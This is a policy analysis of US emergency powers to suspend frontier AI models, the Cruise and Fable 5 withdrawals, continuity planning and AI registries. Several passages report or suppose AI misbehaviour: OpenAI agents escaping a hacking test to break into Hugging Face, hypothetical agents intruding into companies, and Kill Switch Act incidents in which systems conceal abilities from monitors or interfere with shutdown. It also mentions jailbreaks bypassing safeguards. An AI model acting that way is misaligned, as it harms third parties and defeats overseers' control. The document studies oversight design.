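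Section 8 would also restrict the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes it as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the text applies this limit to the president too. The background is the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models. LawAI called it a serious problem that the government had improvised a response from legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. Section 8 would not completely prevent a repeat, since it applies only to action taken wholly or substantially because of such a risk. Officials who cited espionage instead could argue that they were free to use other laws.

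Later drafts may change these provisions. The changes that Lau and colleagues list in Trahan's revision do not concern emergency orders. This is only weak evidence that section 8 will stay the same, since the full text had not appeared by the end of November. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language in the bill to keep models contained and for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

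### Other emergency powers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), supported it because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down models, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a company could receive an order under it and not know how to comply quickly.

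The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include:

- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
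- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the first of these requires harm, so the Secretary could act on a very minor loss of control. But the response must be proportionate to the incident, and could be as mild as suspending one account. A company under an order would have to notify users where practicable and preserve the model's weights and activity data, which would help investigators. The Secretary would then check that the company had complied, for example through an audit or on-site inspection.

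The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the order stands, whereas under the FRONTIER Act official delay ends the order. An order could therefore outlast the danger, because a company that fixed the fault in the third week could no longer ask for reconsideration, although it could still petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

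The two time limits match those for emergency orders in aviation. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately, and the airline has 48 hours to dispute the emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, then has five days to decide the dispute. In both AI bills, by contrast, the department that issued the order conducts the first review.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for an order. In California, the November report by Governor Newsom's experts recommends giving the state the power to shut down models in an emergency. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably allow such a power, because its limits on state law don't mention shutdowns. But it could still block the audits and reports California would use to learn of a danger. Trahan's revision would reduce that problem by preserving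 stricter state laws.

In the table, "silent" means that the bill has no provision on the point, and a dash leaves it open.

| Proposal | Who decides | Danger threshold | When the order takes effect | Duration | Review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary view that there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | On service | Up to 45 days | Department hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
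| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Full written finding of the same risk | On service | Up to 90 days, renewable | District court in Washington, D.C., then the D.C. Circuit | Same |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Immediate steps "as soon as practicable" | Silent | Department reconsideration; D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day |
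| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | – | After the judge approves it | – | Judge decides first | – |
| California's November 2026 recommendation | – | An emergency | – | – | – | – |

Senate negotiators have their own draft on the same question. In Britain, a clause tabled in October 2026 would add an emergency power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lau and colleagues also report support from a business leaders' group, the Leadership Now Project, whose plan would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

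### Testing the thresholds on a break-in

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test case because it was alarming but caused no mass harm. According to Roll Call, the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased OpenAI model, and the attack happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking abilities. Now suppose a slightly larger case in which an agent in a similar evaluation breaks into three outside companies. Nobody is hurt, and each company spends $20 million on repairs.

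The FRONTIER Act's list covers the agent's conduct, since it carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded its developer's control. The law also covers development and internal use, so it does not matter that the break-in began in a test. But even if all $60 million in repairs counts as property damage from one incident, the total is only 6% of the $1 billion threshold.

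That does not rule out an order, because the threshold concerns the risk of future harm. The Secretary would have to show that if the model kept running, it could foreseeably contribute to a much worse incident. Computer attacks can reach that scale. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If testers thought the agent had a 1% chance of causing similar damage within a month, the expected loss would be $100 million. But the bill doesn't specify whether a 1% chance makes a risk "material".

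The company would have several other arguments. The harm must come from a single incident, so the Secretary could not reach $1 billion by adding up a hundred unrelated break-ins. But a hundred break-ins by copies of one agent over a weekend might well count as one incident. A fall in the victims' share prices does not count as property damage, and lost sales may not either. The company could also say that it had already stopped the test, so no danger remained. Whether that is right depends on how the agent got out, and if nobody knows, the next test could end the same way.

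The Secretary would have a better case for a narrow order that stopped hacking tests with any internet connection until an outside expert had checked that the test systems were isolated. A full shutdown of the company's public chatbot would be hard to defend on this evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness. It can apply without any damage if an agent pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, as the agent in the Hugging Face breach seems to have done. But a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately look for faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in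 the previous year, which is impossible for a model that has never been on sale.

The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the test ended when the agent escaped. That argument is reasonable, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the rule on revenue would still be an obstacle. The bill might therefore not cover the kind of incident its sponsor cites to promote it. In August, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quoted Lieu as saying that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies".

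If the same agent broke into the same companies while working for a paying customer, and its developer met the revenue test, Homeland Security could issue an order immediately. The Commerce Department would still need a forecast of mass harm.

Lowering the FRONTIER Act's numbers would help only a little, since officials would still have to predict the size of the next incident. A threshold that depends on how much the order restricts would be better. Officials could then halt similar tests for two weeks after an unexplained escape into outside systems, without forecasting deaths or damage. They should have to meet something close to the present standard before taking a public service away from millions of users.

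### Should a judge decide first?

Requiring a judge's approval first is mainly meant to prevent abuse and error. A cabinet secretary who can shut down a company's main product on a preliminary view could use that power as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Thezvi's worry that officials might deny a permit to a businessman they disliked applies even more to an order with immediate effect. A judge has no stake in the dispute and would make officials set out their evidence before the order harmed the company. If the courts treat a model as speech, a judge's prior approval would also make the law easier to defend, since *Freedman v. Maryland* requires a prompt court decision.

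Federal courts issue temporary restraining orders within hours when necessary, sometimes without hearing from the other side. There is also a precedent in product safety, where the Consumer Product Safety Commission goes to a federal district court to have an imminently hazardous product seized or to get an order against the seller.

Unlike a dangerous toaster, though, an AI system could copy itself to other computers while the lawyers write their application, which is the main argument for acting immediately. An agent already inside other companies' networks could do irreversible damage in an afternoon, and a thief needs only hours to copy a model's weights. The judge would also have to understand unfamiliar technical evidence, some of it classified. Under that pressure, many judges would probably defer to the government, so the company would gain less protection than it expected, and the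 public would still have had to wait for the suspension.

The choice depends on how long a mistake would last as well as on how fast the danger grows. Suppose there is a probability p that the danger is real, in which case each day of delay causes harm H. Going to a judge takes D days. If the danger is not real, a shutdown costs C a day and lasts T days until somebody corrects it. A judge would refuse a share s of these mistaken requests. Ignoring cases where the judge wrongly refuses a justified order, acting immediately is better when:

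p × H × D > (1 − p) × s × C × T

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the danger is real and that a shutdown costs $20 million a day. Asking a judge first would delay the shutdown by one day but catch half of the mistakes. If a mistaken order lasts 45 days, the longest term for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, acting immediately is better only if the real danger would cause more than about $4 billion of harm a day. If a judge reviews the order after three days and corrects any mistake, the threshold falls to $270 million a day. Fast review therefore makes it much easier to justify acting before a judge has ruled.

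The best rule is probably that the order takes effect immediately but lapses unless a judge confirms it within 72 hours. Similarly, under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent in an emergency without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A judge reviewing an AI suspension would ask whether the evidence made serious danger plausible and whether a narrower order would be enough. The Secretary could then have the rest of the 45 days to complete the technical assessment and hold the full hearing.

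Three days is not much time to assess a frontier model, so the court should have technical advisers with security clearances on call. Under this rule, officials could act immediately in urgent cases, such as ordering a stop to an agent that is still inside other companies' systems. The law should require them to go to the judge first when they have time, as they would if their case depended on a disputed biology test from two months ago.

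## What happens when permission is withdrawn

When officials order a system out of service, its users have to manage without it while the developer tries to regain permission. This happened in California in 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In June 2026 the federal government did something similar to two of Anthropic's models, even though no law required a licence to release them.

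### Cruise's driverless permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned from another agency that the car then dragged a pedestrian. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

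The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds. The department suspended the permit to carry the public because it found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the permit to test without a driver because it found that Cruise's conduct created an unreasonable risk and that public safety required an immediate suspension. Because the grounds included misrepresentation, Cruise could not expect to get its permits back just by correcting the software.

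The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps it had to take before reapplying, and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so engineers could keep working on the cars. It had five days to appeal the suspension. Instead, it halted its driverless service across the United States.

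California also divides authority over driverless taxis. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) welcomed the suspension but called on the state's Public Utilities Commission to reverse its decision to let the companies expand without limit. A paid driverless service needed approval from both the DMV and the commission, so either could stop it. That is good for safety, but a company in Cruise's position has to satisfy both before it can return.

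Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars and its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut about 900 jobs. During 2024 it resumed driving in a few cities with people at the wheel, and paid penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with that agency and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a month later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

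The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the cost of being off the road for a year. General Motors also blamed competition and the expense of expanding the service, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. Passengers lost very little, because San Francisco still had ordinary taxis, buses and Waymo, a rival driverless service.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

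On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, effective immediately, covering its Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had barred access by any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

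According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything.

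Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, a detail the first statement omitted. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

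If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may also have feared that a method that worked on a minor task would work on a serious one, since the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

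UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* warned business customers that the returning models differed from the ones they had lost. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks customers' harmless coding work more often than before.

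Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models "and future models". Anthropic's own list includes early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises may be good policy, but they go well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

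### An unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

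Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer covers only what section 3 itself authorises. Commerce relied instead on export law, which uses licences. Lutnick's letter confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed one to export the models. So for 18 days, giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 required an actual licence.

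GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. On 26 June OpenAI released it to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman had planned an open launch and said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to wait, but what had just happened to Anthropic may have influenced its decision.

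The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without rules. Officials set the standards, help decide who gets a model early and determine when the public may have it, yet Congress never gave them this power and outsiders cannot read the standards. The centre is a liberal think tank, but people on the right have made the same argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

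Not everyone who wants licensing would object to the export controls or the GPT-5.6 request. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

A White House official confirmed to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was finished but gave no details. The administration has stressed throughout that participation is voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's description of the June episode. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

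Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on 4 August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the companies nor the government had to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it had taken place. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

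Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised on 4 November that a government task force would publish a list of all the laws that apply to AI laboratories within a week or two. The list does not seem to have appeared by the end of the month. Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could publish the threshold at which a model becomes subject to review while keeping the tests classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train for it.

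### The risk of political misuse

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, they hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. Outsiders would struggle to notice either if the rules were unpublished.

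The administration and Anthropic were also already in conflict. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. After the June directive, Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

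Public evidence does not settle whether the government imposed the controls because of a grudge against Anthropic. It lifted them in under three weeks and also asked OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract, to hold back a model, so other explanations are plausible. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the controls by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. Because of the secrecy, officials cannot prove they acted in good faith, even if they did.

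Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That prediction now looks overconfident, because Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them. A company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

A November change to the export rules probably does not prevent a repeat. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Commerce removed its general control on model weights, effective 19 November. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, because that power does not depend on the general control.

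The people who test models for the government may be losing some independence too. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an informal arrangement in which the federal testing centre reports to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Some people think the closer link could bring it more money, which it needs because its budget is only $10 million a year. A licensing law should still require testers to file their findings before any political appointee sees them, so that a court could later compare the findings with the licensing decision.

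### What officials can switch off

Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Officials have much less control over a model that runs somewhere else.

| Where the model runs | How officials can stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | Order the developer to close access | Internal use, if the order does not cover it |
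| A cloud company's computers | Order the developer and the cloud company to close access | Very little, if both comply |
| A customer's computers | Enforce a duty to stop, or let an access key expire | Use by customers who kept a working copy |
| A foreign developer's computers | Block sales, payments and local hosting | Access through foreign intermediaries |
| Any computer, after the developer has published the weights | Take down download pages and ban commercial use | Private use and altered copies |

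Permission is hardest to withdraw effectively when a model's weights have been published. Officials can order the developer and the main download sites to remove the files, and can forbid businesses to offer the model as a service. Most law-abiding users will comply, but someone who wants to misuse the model has a strong reason to keep a copy. The order could also make the remaining copies less safe, because the developer would stop issuing corrections.

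Before allowing a developer to publish a model's weights, an authority could require it to offer the model through an API for six months, while the model can still be switched off. This would delay the benefits of open models, such as letting a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, and it would not address dangers that appear after the weights are published. A developer that published weights lawfully should not be punished for failing to recall them, because recalling them is impossible.

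Some customers, such as a bank concerned about security, might run a private copy of a model that the developer has not published. The authority first needs to know who has these copies, so a licence should require the developer to keep a list. It should also require each customer's contract to include a duty to stop running the model if permission is withdrawn. The software could also require a new digital key every seven days. If the developer stopped issuing keys, the copies would shut down after 3.5 days on average and seven at most. A skilled customer might defeat this lock. A failed renewal could also shut down a hospital's copy by accident, so the keys need a backup.

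When a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot easily see whether it has stopped. Officials would need records of which programs ran on the company's computers, and inspectors able to check them. Officials would not normally want to end all internal use, because engineers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver is a useful precedent, and a suspended AI developer could likewise keep running the model on an isolated system, with a short list of approved staff. The June directive handled this poorly because it shut out employees by nationality, presumably including some who could have helped fix the safeguards.

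The authority has nobody to fine when a foreign developer has no local office. Officials can make it hard for the company to sell to local customers, but individuals will find ways around a block. One of the eight models that could reproduce the exploit was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. An American order could not have withdrawn that model. Officials should therefore ask what users can get elsewhere before they impose a costly shutdown, but they still should not ignore dangerous American models, particularly if those models are far ahead of foreign ones.

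Withdrawal also affects people abroad who had no part in the decision. British customers lost Fable 5 because of an American security concern, and had no obvious way to object. Authorities in different countries could at least agree to warn each other before withdrawing a widely used model, or immediately afterwards in an emergency.

### When users depend on the model

The June shutdown was a mild test of how much customers depend on a model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have rebuilt their work around it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. A hospital that had used the same model to summarise patient records for two years would be in a much worse position, because before switching it would have to check that another model summarises records accurately, adjust its software and sign a new privacy agreement. If that took six weeks, an immediate shutdown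 would leave doctors without the tool for that long, and the staff who once did the work by hand may have left.

Government agencies can have the same problem. When Trump told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice in June.

How long a wind-down can safely last depends on the source of the danger. Suppose officials fear that the public will misuse a chatbot, vetted hospitals account for 2% of its use, and hospital users are one-tenth as likely as other users to misuse it. Hospitals would then account for about 0.2% of the misuse (0.02 × 0.1 ÷ 0.982), so officials could close the public service immediately and give hospitals two months to move to another system, at very little risk.

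If the model itself is acting against its operators or an intruder can control it, a hospital's good intentions offer no protection, and the hospital's copy would have to stop along with the rest. Officials should therefore decide on the wind-down separately for each kind of user and danger.

A substitute also needs enough capacity for new customers. If the withdrawn model handles 40% of the market's requests and all its users move to competitors, the competitors' load rises by about 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6). They may not have enough computers to handle it. Hospitals and emergency services would then need priority over people who used the model for entertainment.

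### Continuity plans as a licence condition

Other regulators make companies plan for failure. Large American banks must submit resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could close in an orderly way. In the European Union, banks and insurers must have exit strategies for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. AI licensing could combine the two by requiring developers to plan for the withdrawal of their systems and critical users to plan for losing access to them.

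For the company that licensed its chatbot and hospital tool on 1 March, the condition might require the following before launch:

- a current list of customers whose work affects life, health or essential public services
- controls that can close access by customer, feature and country without shutting down everything
- an older or more limited model, already licensed and tested, to which critical customers can switch
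- a schedule of notice periods, with the circumstances in which officials can shorten them
- a yearly exercise in which some customers actually switch to the substitute for a day.

Selective controls would have made a big difference in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company comply with a similar order without disconnecting its American users, but would require it to collect sensitive information about every user. Orders would be better designed around verified organisations and particular features, which developers can restrict with much less personal data.

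A substitute for a withdrawn system must not have the same fault. An older model from the same company may share the weakness, and it will also be unavailable if officials revoke the whole company's licence. A large hospital should therefore keep a tested alternative from another developer. Keeping one is expensive, so the duty should apply only where an interruption could seriously hurt people, and not, for example, to a small shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

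Planning also makes the authority's threats more believable, because officials will hesitate less to withdraw a model if hospitals have an alternative.

### How a suspended system returns

The DMV told Cruise on the first day which steps to take, although it kept wide discretion over whether Cruise had done enough. The first letter Anthropic received did not explain the problem. An AI authority should tell a company at the outset what it must do, as the DMV did, but should also commit to answering an application within a fixed time, because the company loses customers while it waits.

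The conditions for restoring permission should match the reason for suspending it. If a safeguard has failed, the developer should explain why, repair it and let independent testers attack the new version. As at renewal, the testers should try new attacks as well as the reported one. According to Anthropic, federal testers examined both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the public cannot check the testers' methods.

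If the company has misled officials, the authority needs a reason to trust the company's reports again, which a technical repair does not provide. It could require an outside investigation, replace self-reporting with direct access to records for a year, and bar the managers responsible from preparing safety evidence. These conditions would be excessive for a company that had reported a fault promptly and honestly.

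An agreed scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first two. A public scale like this could guide decisions to suspend a model as well as to restore it, but the authority should set the scores that lead to action, because the companies drafting the scale have an interest in keeping their models available.

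Bringing a repaired system back in stages limits the damage if the repair fails, though the choice of users affects what officials can learn. Suppose the system still gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations, and monitoring catches a fifth of these failures. In a trial of one million conversations, monitoring would catch two failures on average, with about a 14% chance of catching none (e⁻²). With 1.5 million conversations, that chance would fall to about 5%.

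That calculation assumes that people in the trial use the system as the public would. Trusted organisations, the first to regain Mythos 5, are unlikely to try to break its safeguards, so weeks of trouble-free use by them would be little evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. The authority should hire testers to attack the system throughout the trial, then open it to the public with closer monitoring for a few months. If the results stay within the agreed limits, the authority should lift the extra conditions on a date fixed in advance.

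## Registries of AI systems that exist today

A hospital that relies on a model needs somewhere to check whether the model's licence is current, restricted or suspended. No public register of frontier model licences seems to exist yet. The EU, China and New York have or are preparing registers of AI systems or their developers, and several governments list the algorithms their own departments use. In most of these registers, an entry means only that someone has filled in a form, but a customer could easily mistake it for official approval.

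### The EU database of high-risk systems

Under *Article 49* of the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must register itself and the software in an EU database before putting it on the market, because Annex III lists this use as high-risk. Private employers who buy the software do not have to register. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users of a system have to register only if they are public authorities or EU bodies, or act on behalf of one.

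*Annex VIII* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act lists what goes into a registry entry. The company gives the software's name and purpose, the data it uses, roughly how it works, the countries where it is on sale, and whether the company has withdrawn or recalled it. The company also uploads its instructions for use and its declaration that the software meets the act's requirements. If an outside assessor has certified the software, the entry includes the certificate and its expiry date. A city council that uses the software must add a summary of how it might affect people's rights.

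Most of the information in the EU database will be public. The European Commission's *Article 71* (2026) also calls for machine-readable data, so a researcher could download the entries for every hiring tool at once. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that do not apply to these systems, so even officials will find less information there. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

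The company enters the data and must keep it up to date, but the annex sets no deadline for corrections. The act does not require officials to check an entry before it appears, so the database is a record of what companies have filed. Some entries will include a certificate showing that an outsider has approved the system, but many will not.

### A duty to register with nowhere to file

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is not open yet. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. The duty to register systems in it may already apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. However, the duty to register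 comes from Article 49, which is in Section 5, and that section kept its original date of 2 August 2026.

The hiring company can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027, when the rules in Section 1 that make a system high-risk start to apply. Read literally, though, the law has required it to register since August in a database that does not exist. *EU database*, an unofficial guide, puts the maximum fine for failing to register at €15 million or 3% of turnover. But that fine depends on a list of providers' duties in Section 3, which also starts to apply in December 2027, so it is hard to see how anyone could punish the company before then.

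Even when the database opens, many systems will be missing from it. Under the amended act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, as saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. A member of the European Parliament told Soares that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

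A provider can claim an exemption by deciding that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that these providers should no longer have to register. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry mostly welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains that the final law kept the duty to register but reduced the information they must provide.

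The amendment deleted two fields from these entries, one listing the countries where the system is on sale and the other briefly summarising why the provider thinks it is not high-risk. A journalist will be able to see which exemption the hiring company relied on, but not its reasons. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union calls registration of these systems crucial for public accountability and says the change makes the duty more proportionate. The change seems to save the company little work, because it still has to write the full assessment, which national authorities can ask to see, and summarising it would have taken perhaps an hour.

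### The EU list of general-purpose models with systemic risk

The models behind chatbots do not go into this database unless somebody builds them into a high-risk system. The AI Act provides a separate list for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model itself. The Commission must publish this list and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

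The act does not specify what the list should contain besides the models, or when the Commission must first publish it. The Commission had not done so by late 2025, although the rules for these models had applied since August, and there is no clear sign that it has since. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a developer has notified the Commission of a model or persuaded it that the model falls outside the category.

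A model's presence on this list would mean that the EU considers it capable enough to pose a risk to the whole market. The listing would not be a permission either, and a customer would be wrong to see it as a mark of quality.

### China's filings

China has the largest and longest-running of these registers. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within 10 working days of starting the service. A company gives its name, the type of algorithm and where it is used, along with a self-assessment and a description for publication. It must report any change within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending the service. If the papers are complete, officials issue a filing number within 30 working days, and the company has to display it.

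The Cyberspace Administration of China published its first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A similar filing duty followed in 2023 for tools that generate or alter text, images, sound and video, and those lists now run to thousands of entries. The public sees a short description of each algorithm but not the self-assessment. A company that ignores an order to file risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) and may have to stop updating its service. Companies file these algorithms after launch, so the filing number confirms registration and does not grant permission to operate.

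Generative AI services for the public go through a stricter procedure, although Chinese officials use the same word for it, *bei'an*, or filing. The provider must first pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Officials can then run their own tests. In practice, a company waits for the result before launching, as Baidu did with its chatbot Ernie Bot, which opened to the general public in August 2023.

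The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Apps that only connect to a model another company has already filed can use a shorter local procedure, and about 300 had done so by then. The published list gives each model's name, company, province and filing date, but not its test results. Updates mostly add new names, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a service listed in 2023 still runs the model that officials assessed.

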